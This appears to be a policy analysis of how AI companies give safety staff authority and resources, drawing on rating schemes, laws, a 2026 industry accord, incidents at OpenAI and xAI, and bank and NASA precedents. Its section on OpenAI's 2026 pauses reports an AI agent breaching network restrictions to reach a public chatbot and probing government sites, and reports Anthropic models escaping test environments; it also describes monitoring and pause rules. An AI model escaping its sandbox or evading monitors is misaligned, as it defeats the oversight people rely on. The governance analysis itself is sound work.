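OpenAI's experience suggests that a company promising its safety teams a percentage of its computing power also has to specify what the percentage is of, when the teams will get it, what work counts, and who can take it away. For example, the company could promise its alignment and testing teams at least 10% of the computing power it uses for research and training each quarter, and require the board's consent for any reduction. An auditor could then compare the company's usage records with the promise.

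Basing the share on the computing power used for research and training, rather than on all computing power, would keep customer growth from distorting it. A company that gains millions of customers needs many more chips to answer their questions, but it may not need many more to test its models for dangerous abilities.

A safety team with a guaranteed share of chips would not have to ask for them from the people it might need to challenge. NASA pays for its independent engineering oversight separately from the projects under review for a similar reason. A fixed share could be wasteful if the safety team had no experiments ready to run, but the company could let other teams borrow idle chips, provided the safety team could reclaim them at short notice. The board might also set the share too low, or the team might use its chips badly.

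Companies might object that publishing such figures would help competitors. A detailed breakdown could show which research a company thinks is promising, but a total headcount and a single percentage would reveal much less. A company that still objected could give those two figures to an auditor or regulator in confidence.

### What the rules require

Laws and voluntary agreements on AI usually deal with who is responsible for risk. Fewer require companies to give those people staff and money.

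| Rule | Status | Authority | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with a binding law | Assigned responsibilities and independent oversight, but no explicit veto for safety staff | "Appropriate" people, money and computing power |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Law | A description of governance practices | No specific requirement |
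| Illinois's SB 315 | Law | A description of governance practices, with a yearly outside audit | No specific requirement |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | An internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee | A team, but no reported minimum size or budget |

#### The European code

The EU code is the only one of these that clearly covers both authority and resources. Under Measure 8.1, companies must assign responsibility for serious risks at every level of the organisation. At least one member of the management body supports and monitors the work, someone such as a head of internal audit checks it, and a board committee or another independent body oversees it. Under Measure 8.2, the people with these responsibilities should receive appropriate staff, money and computing power, as well as access to information.

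Under the code, companies are to base release decisions on whether a model's risks are acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, however, the code does not give safety staff a veto over that judgment.

"Appropriate" is also no more precise than "sufficient". But a regulator, unlike a rater, can insist on answers. Companies that sign the code must keep records of their evaluations, safeguards and main risk decisions for at least ten years, and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. The office could use these records to see whether a test was cut short, and then ask how many people were available to run it.

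The code may already have influenced what companies write. Meta's promise of "human, financial, and computational resources" uses almost the same words as Measure 8.2. It is much harder to tell whether the code has also influenced Meta's budget.

#### The American state laws

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to have safety frameworks that describe how they set up internal governance to carry out their promises, and how they review risks and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. A developer could apparently comply by accurately describing a system in which the chief executive makes every decision. The governance provisions that the Future of Life Institute summarises set no minimum for staff, money or computing power.

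These laws could still make a company's own promises about resources enforceable. California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, so a promise of sufficient resources in that framework might have legal force. But a cautious lawyer would probably advise the company to keep the promise vague and leave out any figure. A regulator with access to usage records could show that a company had missed a target of 20%, but would struggle to prove that its resources were not "sufficient".

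Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of whether large developers comply with its rules on safety frameworks. If a framework promised a specific number of testers, the auditor could check that number against staff records that outsiders never see, but if it promised only sufficient resources, the auditor would have to decide what counted as sufficient.

#### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe its commitments as voluntary in *AISN #83*. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump called the accord morally binding.

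The accord calls for four layers of protection: controls that monitor a company's models during training and use, an internal team that checks whether those controls work, an outside auditor who does the same, and an independent board committee. The committee receives reports from the people running the controls, the internal team and the auditor, and must make sure the company fixes any problems.

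This could strengthen the safety staff's authority by giving them a way to reach directors. But Mascellino doesn't mention any right for the staff to stop a release or any minimum budget for their work.

The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on some in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

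The deadline for the team could matter most at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. But a company could apparently meet the deadline with a team of two people. The team's job is to check that the controls work, not to build them or test models for new dangers. A company might staff the team generously and still leave its researchers short of computing power.

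The outside auditors may prove more useful for judging resources. They could ask for payroll and computing records, interview testers, and find out how often managers refused the safety team's requests. Under the accord, they assess whether controls work, and a shortage of staff is an obvious reason controls might fail. But according to Stan, the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

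#### Earlier voluntary commitments

Companies already promised to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" in the safety commitments they made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Mistral signed the commitments but still hasn't published a safety framework, so outsiders can't see who has these responsibilities or what resources they have.

A voluntary Chinese standard goes slightly further. It covers whether senior leaders assign responsibilities and allocate sufficient resources, and also whether the organisation keeps "resource reserves" for managing risk. A reserve could work as a protected budget if managers couldn't spend it on products, but the institute's summary of the standard doesn't mention that restriction.

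Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba have also signed a Chinese industry commitment to appoint a leader for AI safety and set up specialised teams. Of the three, only Z.ai answered the institute's survey, so there is no comparable staffing figure for the other two.

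## Has authority on paper held in practice at AI companies?

SaferAI's scores measure what companies have promised, not whether they keep their promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause errors in both directions. Scores will be too high for companies that promise a lot and do little, and too low for those that work carefully but publish little. Without independent audits, outsiders can't tell which scores are wrong.

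A company can also keep a weak promise. SaferAI gives credit for a danger threshold even if the company has set it so high that a model could do serious harm without reaching it. A company can likewise earn marks for hiring outside auditors who lack expertise or independence.

The Future of Life Institute, which can't verify companies' reports either, called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" in its July 2026 index. It had found that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave reassuring public messages that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

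A better test is what happened when somebody used a power, or had good reason to. Few such cases are public.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. On paper, the board had very strong authority. It ran the nonprofit that controlled the business, its duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors, and it needed nobody else's consent to dismiss him.

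Altman returned within five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, had offered to hire them. The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make employees stay and work for a successor. Three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board.

The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so the dispute was not clearly about safety.

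Dismissing a popular chief executive is also much more drastic than delaying a model. Few employees would resign over a two-week delay, and Zico Kolter has testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has since delayed releases without anyone pushing back. The events of 2023 are therefore only weak evidence that a veto over releases would fail, though they are better evidence that a board can't count on its most extreme power when most of the staff object.

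None of the three scorecards existed at the time. SaferAI later gave OpenAI's board committee a mark of 90%, partly because the board has a written right to reverse management's decisions, but the mark doesn't account for how the board's biggest reversal ended. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers can consider the episode when they grade company structure, but their grades don't show whether they did.

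### Grok 4's missing model card

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the promised evaluation results, and published a model card about six weeks later. The framework named nobody with the power to hold back a release until the results were ready, so the promise had no clear authority behind it.

xAI had also included specific danger thresholds in a draft of its framework. Grok 4's hacking abilities exceeded them, according to Stelling and colleagues, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. A draft isn't binding, and xAI may have had technical reasons for the change. But if the thresholds had been in force, somebody would have had to explain why the launch could go ahead.

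SaferAI's marks barely reflect any of this. Stelling and colleagues give xAI 75% for its commitments on public risk reporting, despite the missing model card. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also received 75%, and none of the twelve companies scored higher.

They did mark xAI down for weakening its promises. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it might give outside testers unredacted versions of what it publishes. xAI lost marks for rewriting a promise but not for breaking one. This gives a company a reason to leave a promise in its framework even if it doesn't expect to honour it.

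The Future of Life Institute lowered xAI's overall grade from D to F between December 2025 and July 2026. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in the company's risk assessment. But too much else had changed by then for anyone to attribute the lower grade to the late model card.

### Weakened promises to pause

METR lists conditions for halting development among the common elements of AI companies' safety policies. A promise to halt under set conditions can strengthen a safety team that has no veto, because the team only has to convince the chief executive that the conditions have been met, not that stopping is wise.

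The Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers had weakened or abandoned these promises by mid-2026. The table also lists SaferAI's earlier marks for those developers' policies on halting development.

| Company | Change reported by the institute | SaferAI's mark (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replaced a promise to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending on competitors | 50% |
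| OpenAI | Left room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | Effectively dropped the commitments in earlier versions | 25% or less |
| Meta | Retreated from its earlier commitments | 50% |

Anthropic's change in February 2026 removed a promise that safety officers could otherwise have invoked later, and it did not require anyone to overrule the safety team. Under the previous policy, the board approved changes and the company consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) about them. If Anthropic followed that procedure, the bodies with authority over the promise either supported its removal or failed to prevent it.

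The previous policy already had an exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

There is a serious argument for exceptions like this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. The company might lose customers and researchers without making the world any safer.

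An exception based on competitors also weakens the safety team's position. The team can test its own company's model but usually can't inspect a competitor's safeguards. Managers who want to launch could claim that a competitor is already taking the same risk, and the team would struggle to prove them wrong.

OpenAI limits its exception by promising to confirm that the risks have changed, disclose any adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than is normal in the industry. It also says an adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI had disclosed an adjustment, but the other conditions leave more to the company's judgment.

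Anthropic explained its change at length, while Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording in Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks. An explanation lets outsiders judge the reasons for a change, but it doesn't give the safety team back the leverage it lost.

Neither scorecard has a large, visible penalty for dropping a pause promise. Even if SaferAI cut Anthropic's mark for this criterion from 50% to zero, the company's overall score would fall by only about 1.6 points. The Future of Life Institute told Anthropic to reverse the change, but its panel still raised the framework's grade.

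### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI then halted some of its most important work twice in one summer, despite having weakened its promise to pause.

The first halt followed the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided task by task what could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold at that point.

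The second halt began after an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped that training run and has said it will not restart it.

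OpenAI later extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates this decision to 25 September. The pause ended on 1 October.

#### Who ordered them?

OpenAI has not made clear who ordered either pause. Its August announcement attributes the decisions only to "we" and mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) nor the SSC. The September statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) also uses only "we". These statements show that OpenAI can stop training, but not that its safety staff or board committee can make it stop.

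The SAG may have had an indirect role, because it can decide that a model has reached the Critical threshold and so needs safeguards during development. OpenAI determined on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had crossed the threshold.

But the dates suggest that this determination did not trigger the first pause. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August. If it had ended by then, it began by 4 August, three days before the determination. Condon puts the first halt in July. Early evidence about Astra may have contributed, since OpenAI cited it, but the Hugging Face incident seems the more likely trigger.

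The monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August are clearer evidence of staff authority. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule comes closer to a veto than the SAG's advice does, because staff can act without first persuading the chief executive. If they are still unsure after half an hour, the activity stops. However, the rule covers individual training runs and tests rather than releases, and the safety team shares the power with researchers who may want the work to continue. The rule also depends on monitoring, which OpenAI estimates takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what it uses to run the monitored models.

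#### How much do the pauses prove?

OpenAI says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But its pauses came after serious incidents, while lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, so a chief executive who cared only about the company's reputation might have paused too. A pause over a danger that no outsider knew about would be stronger evidence that safety staff have influence.

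The Future of Life Institute graded OpenAI before either pause. Its next panel could credit the pauses under risk governance, the response to safety incidents, or the monitoring of internal models. Only risk governance concerns authority, and if the panel doesn't know who ordered the pauses, it might attribute a chief executive's caution to the safety team's authority.

Around the time the second pause ended, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They alleged that the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said they had committed a "breach of trust" by mishandling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

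The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could make other employees more reluctant to object. A team's power to stop a training run is less effective if its members are afraid to use it.

The raters had already found some weakness here. SaferAI gave OpenAI 25% for its speak-up culture, because OpenAI's framework includes a policy for raising concerns but no commitment against retaliation. In July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found OpenAI's record on whistleblowing inconsistent with its policy.

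### Good practice that earns no marks

SaferAI can also underrate a company that does more than it promises. Anthropic described in 2022 how it searched its models for dangers without a fixed list of what to look for. Yet no company in SaferAI's study scores above 10% for a commitment to identify unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that they can't tell from an old research paper whether a company still follows a practice.

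Anthropic may also have paused some work without having promised to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic argued its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. But 北京商报 reported in late September that Anthropic had paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work after its own models escaped from test environments. If that is correct, Anthropic acted more cautiously than its public position suggested, though SaferAI's method would give it no credit for this.

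Overrating a company seems a more serious error than underrating it, because an underrated company can publish more about what it does, while an overrated one has little reason to correct its score. Publishing carries a legal risk, but Stelling and colleagues reply that frameworks are meant to provide this kind of accountability.

A company with good but unwritten habits also deserves to lose some marks for authority. An employee who wants to delay a launch has no written rule to cite, and a new chief executive can end the custom without telling anyone. A low mark for sparse documentation is harder to defend for something like the quality of a company's tests, where the results matter more than the rules.

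### What evidence of use could a rater ask for?

A rater could ask each company for a yearly count of safety reviews, objections, delays and overrides. The number of overrides means little without the number of objections. Suppose one company reports 40 reviews, eight objections, seven delays and one override, with written reasons for the override. A second company reports 40 reviews and no objections. It did not overrule its safety staff that year, but that may be because they have stopped objecting.

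| Record | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Logged objections | Whether staff raise concerns | Staff may object informally, or be afraid to object |
| Delayed releases | Whether objections change decisions | A product may be late for other reasons |
| Overrides with reasons | How leaders respond to unwelcome advice | Managers may persuade advisers to withdraw an objection first |
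| Committee minutes | Whether directors met before a launch and what they saw | Lawyers may keep the minutes vague |
| Outside auditors' findings | Whether the other records are accurate | The company may limit what auditors see or publish |

Dates would make these records much more useful. If the SAG objected on Tuesday, the SSC met on Thursday and OpenAI postponed a launch planned for Friday, the objection probably mattered. If the SSC did not meet until the following week, the SSC did not stop the launch. Companies could give raters the dates and counts without revealing technical secrets.

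In the September incident, OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run when that assumption proved false. A rater could also ask for a list of such failed assumptions, including who learned of each failure and who decided what to do next. This would show who had authority when the evidence favored stopping.

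Companies seldom volunteer this information. Kolter's account of the SSC's delays became public only through a lawsuit. The Future of Life Institute could request these records in its survey.

An outside auditor would still have to check the answers. In the policy that SaferAI graded, Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the Responsible Scaling Officer had approved a release without asking whether the approval was sensible or whether anyone had pressured the officer into it. None of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

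OpenAI has begun a pilot that might help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot's protocols cover discussions with employees, dispute resolution and publication. But the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised outside researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

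The assessors' main task is to examine OpenAI's technology. To also check how much power safety staff have, they would need to see the SAG's recommendations alongside leadership's decisions, and be free to publish how often the two differed.

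## What do banks and NASA show about power and protected funding?

SaferAI takes many of its governance criteria from older high-risk industries, some of which have long enough records to show whether the criteria work. The best quantitative evidence comes from studies of American banks, which suggest that banks whose risk managers have high standing suffer smaller losses, but that creating a risk manager's post does little by itself. NASA, the US space agency, shows how safety staff can fail when their funding depends on the managers they are supposed to check.

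### Who the risk officer reported to in 2008

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), Aebi, Sabato and Schmid compared the share returns of 372 US banks between July 2007 and December 2008. They could establish who the chief risk officer (a bank's version of an executive risk officer) reported to at only 85 of these banks, mostly larger ones.

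Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board returned about 24 percentage points more than other banks, after allowing for differences such as size, capital and lending. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive returned about 28 points less than other banks. Both differences are about as large as the average loss in value among the 85 banks, which was 26%.

But only seven of the banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could account for much of either result.

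A bank that lets its risk officer bypass the chief executive is probably cautious in other ways too, and those could also explain how it fared in the crisis. Aebi and colleagues used reporting lines from 2006, so losses in the crisis can't have caused them, but the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't reliably rule out a hidden common cause.

Some of their other results cast doubt on grading companies by their organisation charts. Giving the risk officer a seat among the top executives made no detectable difference. Banks with a board risk committee did worse than banks without one, unless the committee met often. The estimates imply that a committee had to meet more than six times a year for the bank to do better, while the average committee met about four times.

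Banks with more independent directors did no better either, and did worse in some of the calculations. Aebi and colleagues suggest that before the crisis boards had pushed managers to maximise shareholders' wealth, which meant taking risks that later went wrong. A director who is independent of the chief executive can still want the company to take more risk.

### An index of risk managers' standing

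Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied fewer banks but followed them for longer. Their 72 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, held 78% of the assets in the US banking system at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they built an index from six facts:

- whether the company had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
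- whether they were among the five best-paid executives
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board committee overseeing risk had an independent director with experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

A statistical method combined these into one score, so the researchers did not have to choose the weights. They compared the score with each company's "tail risk", its average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7% over the whole period.

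Companies that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. A 13% reduction would lower the average loss on a very bad day from 4.7% to about 4.1%, which is useful but leaves most of the risk in place.

The 13% figure comes from comparing each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between companies, such as a cautious culture. But a company that becomes more cautious may promote its risk officer and sell its riskiest assets in the same year, and the comparison can't remove the effect of that change in attitude.

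To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each company's score from how much other companies of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, around the time of a financial crisis in Russia. A company's own attitude to risk shouldn't determine what its peers do. Higher predicted scores still went with lower tail risk, which suggests that strong risk managers have some effect of their own. But companies of similar size also face similar regulators and markets, so the method may not rule out every other explanation. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changing attitudes can't explain the whole result.

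They also found signs that culture matters. The companies that suffered most in 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than others did afterwards, and it remained weaker. If reckless banks don't empower their risk officers even after a bad loss, strong risk officers will mostly be found at banks that were already careful.

It is unclear how the stronger risk managers reduced losses. Companies with higher scores seemed to own fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis, which could have explained the benefit, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled more fully for company size.

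Ellul and Yerramilli also could not identify which part of their index mattered most. When they compared each company with itself over time, neither the risk officer's relative pay nor the quality of the board committee predicted tail risk on its own. Giving separate marks for a risk officer and a committee could therefore mislead, since the benefit may come from having several of these arrangements at once.

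### When the law required a risk officer

After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules that followed it made large US banks adopt some of these arrangements. Banks with at least $10 billion in assets needed a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee. Some banks now had to create posts they had not chosen to create, which gave researchers a way to test whether the posts themselves made a difference.

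Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared these banks with others that already complied. Risk fell in both groups after the law passed, but it did not fall more at the 14 banks that had to add a committee than at the others. The researchers also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, and again found no effect.

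The result for risk officers was worse. At banks that had to appoint one, daily share-price swings were about 23% larger, relative to a typical bank, than the comparison predicted. But this result rests on only four banks, and it disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. Risk rose more during the crisis at banks that already had risk officers, so it had further to fall afterwards, which may explain why the four banks that had to appoint one looked worse.

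These findings conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to, because Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether a bank had a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how important the risk officer was. By 2008, every company in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a risk officer, broadly defined, and many still lost heavily. A bank that creates the post only because the law requires it may give the holder little power.

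*Risk governance*, a study of US bank holding companies after regulators raised their standards, links better performance to practices in which the board sets how much risk the company will accept. By contrast, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, argue that chief risk officers encouraged banks to buy more of the new and complex derivatives that regulators worried about. The officers came in aiming to earn the highest return for a given amount of risk, and derivatives seemed to offer that. The researchers also suggest that having a risk officer made banks feel entitled to take more risk.

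The same thing could happen at an AI company. A head of safety might come to see the job as finding a way to launch each model. The engineers who built the model might also check it less carefully because checking is now someone else's job.

These bank studies cover authority and, at most, the expertise of the people who hold it. None measured the risk officer's budget or number of staff, so they can't show whether a powerful officer with two assistants does as well as one with two hundred.

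### Who paid NASA's safety staff

NASA's experience concerns both authority and resources. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's wing. Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth two weeks later, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's organisation had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

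On paper, NASA's safety staff had considerable power. The agency told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, and its headquarters safety office had to sign a certificate before each flight. But the shuttle programme decided how much safety work to buy from the safety offices at NASA's centres. Its managers therefore paid the people who were supposed to question them, and could reduce that scrutiny by buying less safety work.

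The safety organisation was also chronically short of staff. The shuttle programme's manager was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety but had a safety staff of one. Safety officials could either approve the programme's own analysis or argue against it in a meeting where "the other side almost always has more information and analytic capability". A safety official's approval is worth little if the official lacks the resources to check the analysis.

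Managers refused when engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit. The engineers then had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence those pictures might have provided. According to the board, safety staff stayed largely silent.

Outside reviewers had warned NASA about these weaknesses for 17 years.

| Year | Reviewer | Advice or finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
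| 1986 | Rogers Commission, after the loss of the shuttle Challenger | Create an independent safety office with direct authority and enough staff | NASA created the office, but without direct authority, and safety work still depended on other programmes for money |
| 1990 | General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress | Fund safety staff centrally | NASA did not do so |
| 1999 | Shuttle Independent Assessment Team | Safety staff were not independent enough, and cost-cutting was eroding risk management | The same problems remained in 2003 |
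| 2002 | A task force on contracting out shuttle work | Give an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed for a launch | Columbia launched the following January |

NASA followed the visible part of the 1986 advice by creating a new office with a senior head, but it did not give the office the recommended funding or direct authority. A rating based only on whether the office existed would have shown an improvement.

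The shuttle programme's budget and workforce also fell by 40% in the 1990s, as Warwick reported for the aviation magazine *Flight International*. Because the whole programme had less money, the safety staff's lack of power is too simple an explanation for the accident.

### The board's remedy

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would have "complete control" over the shuttle's technical requirements and any exceptions to them, according to the extract published by Spaceflight Now. The board also wanted an independent safety organisation with authority over safety staff at every level.

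Control over exceptions to safety requirements may have been the most important part. NASA listed 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. A veto over launches would have come too late to fix most of them, because nobody can review thousands of old waivers the week before a flight. An AI company could likewise let someone other than the product managers decide when a model may miss a safety requirement.

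The board drew on organisations with better safety records. The US Navy's submarine safety programme separates technical decisions and their funding from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. The Navy's nuclear reactor programme, whose director serves for at least eight years, had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. The Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. Of the launches it checked, 2.9% failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches.

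These organisations combined authority with money and expertise, so their records can't show which of the three mattered most. The rocket figures are also a rough comparison, because military and commercial launches differ in more than who checks them.

### What NASA did

NASA opened an engineering and safety centre in 2003 that could run its own tests, and gave its chief engineer independent authority over technical requirements. It revised the arrangement in 2006 and now has separate lines of authority for engineering, safety and health. The projects they oversee do not fund them.

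In June 2006, under the new arrangement, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. Neither official pressed the objection further, because the crew could wait on the International Space Station for rescue if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery launched in July and returned safely.

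The two officials could object openly without depending on the shuttle programme for their budgets, which was an improvement on 2003. But they could not veto the agency head's decisions, so their position was closer to that of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group than to that of someone who holds a "key".

The shuttle made 22 flights after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is weaker evidence for the reforms than it seems. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about two in three. The shuttle had also completed 87 flights between the two accidents, under the arrangements that the board condemned.

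### How far the comparison goes

The mechanisms seem to apply to AI companies better than the numbers do. A safety team that has to ask a product manager for computing power is in much the same position as NASA's safety staff were. At a bank or an AI company, a chief executive who wants growth may give a risk officer's warning too little attention, and a committee that seldom meets is unlikely to be much use.

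The bank studies also suggest better questions for a scorecard. SaferAI could ask how often a board committee meets, whether any member can judge the technical evidence, and how the risk officer's pay compares with that of the executives the officer has to challenge.

But researchers can't repeat the bank studies on AI companies. Only three of the 12 companies that SaferAI rated got any credit for an executive risk officer. Even 72 banks were too few to show which parts of the index mattered.

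Researchers also lack a good record of losses for AI companies. They can check a bank's share price every trading day, but the AI disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened. Share prices would be a poor measure of AI safety anyway, because an AI company could make money for its shareholders while putting everyone else at risk. The bank studies mostly show how well risk officers protected the bank and its investors. An AI company's safety staff are also supposed to protect people with no stake in the company, which its investors have less reason to want.

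AI companies also move faster than banks or NASA. In Ellul and Yerramilli's sample, the average risk committee met about five times a year, and the shuttle flew about as often. An AI company can release models more often than that, and can change a model already in use without a new launch. It therefore needs people who can act between meetings, and a yearly budget may be out of date within months.

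Finally, bank supervisors can examine whether a risk officer has real influence. For that reason, Balasubramanyan and colleagues doubted that banks could easily get away with appointing powerless officers. No equivalent supervisor routinely examines safety staff at AI companies, so those companies could more easily give staff titles without power. This matters for the White House Accord because companies are forming internal safety teams to meet a deadline under it, much as some banks appointed risk officers because they had to.

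## Do the ratings treat authority as a substitute for resources or a complement?

SaferAI words some criteria as if safety staff needed both authority and resources, but it adds up the marks so that more of one can make up for less of the other. The Future of Life Institute leaves the question to its reviewers and then averages their answers. Neither explains how it thinks the two interact, so readers have to infer it from the arithmetic, the wording and the reviewers' comments.

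### A test for substitutes and complements

Two inputs are complements if having more of one raises the value of adding to the other, and substitutes if it lowers that value.

Suppose a safety team finds 20% of the dangerous flaws in a company's models and can stop the launch in 80% of the cases where it finds one. It prevents 16% of dangerous launches (0.2 × 0.8). If extra testers raised the share of flaws it finds to 30%, it would prevent 24%, a gain of eight points. If the team could stop only half of those launches, the same testers would add five points. Authority makes the testers more useful in this example, so authority and resources are complements.

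But safety staff can also fix a flaw before anyone decides whether to launch. Suppose researchers fix 80% of dangerous flaws during training, and someone with a veto would catch half of the rest. The veto then prevents ten dangerous launches for every hundred flaws. If the researchers had fixed only 20%, it would have prevented 40. Better-funded research makes the veto less useful in this case, so funding and authority are substitutes.

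Let V(a, r) be the safety a company gets from authority a and resources r. Authority and resources are complements where ∂²V/∂a∂r is positive and substitutes where it is negative.

In a weighted sum, ten more points for staffing add the same amount to the total whatever the mark for authority, so the two are neither complements nor substitutes. The sum is still compensatory, meaning that a high mark on one offsets a low mark on the other. Economists call inputs that trade off at a fixed rate "perfect substitutes". A weighted sum does treat authority as a substitute for staff in that looser sense, but it doesn't imply that a company with a strong veto has less use for testers.

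### Four ways to combine two marks

Suppose Company A scores 80 for authority and 20 for resources, while Company B scores 50 for each. The table shows their totals under four rules for combining the scores, and how much Company A's total would rise with ten more points on either score.

| Rule | Company A | Company B | A's gain from 10 more points for authority | A's gain from 10 more points for resources |
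|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Geometric mean | 40 | 50 | 2.4 | 9 |
| Minimum | 20 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Maximum | 80 | 50 | 10 | 0 |

A rater who uses the average assumes that Company A's authority fully makes up for its shortage of staff. The geometric mean (the square root of the two marks multiplied together) penalises the imbalance, and ranks companies in the same order as multiplying the chance of finding a flaw by the chance of stopping the launch. A rater who uses the minimum assumes that Company A's authority beyond 20 points adds nothing until it hires more people. A rater who uses the maximum assumes that a company needs only authority or staff, not both.

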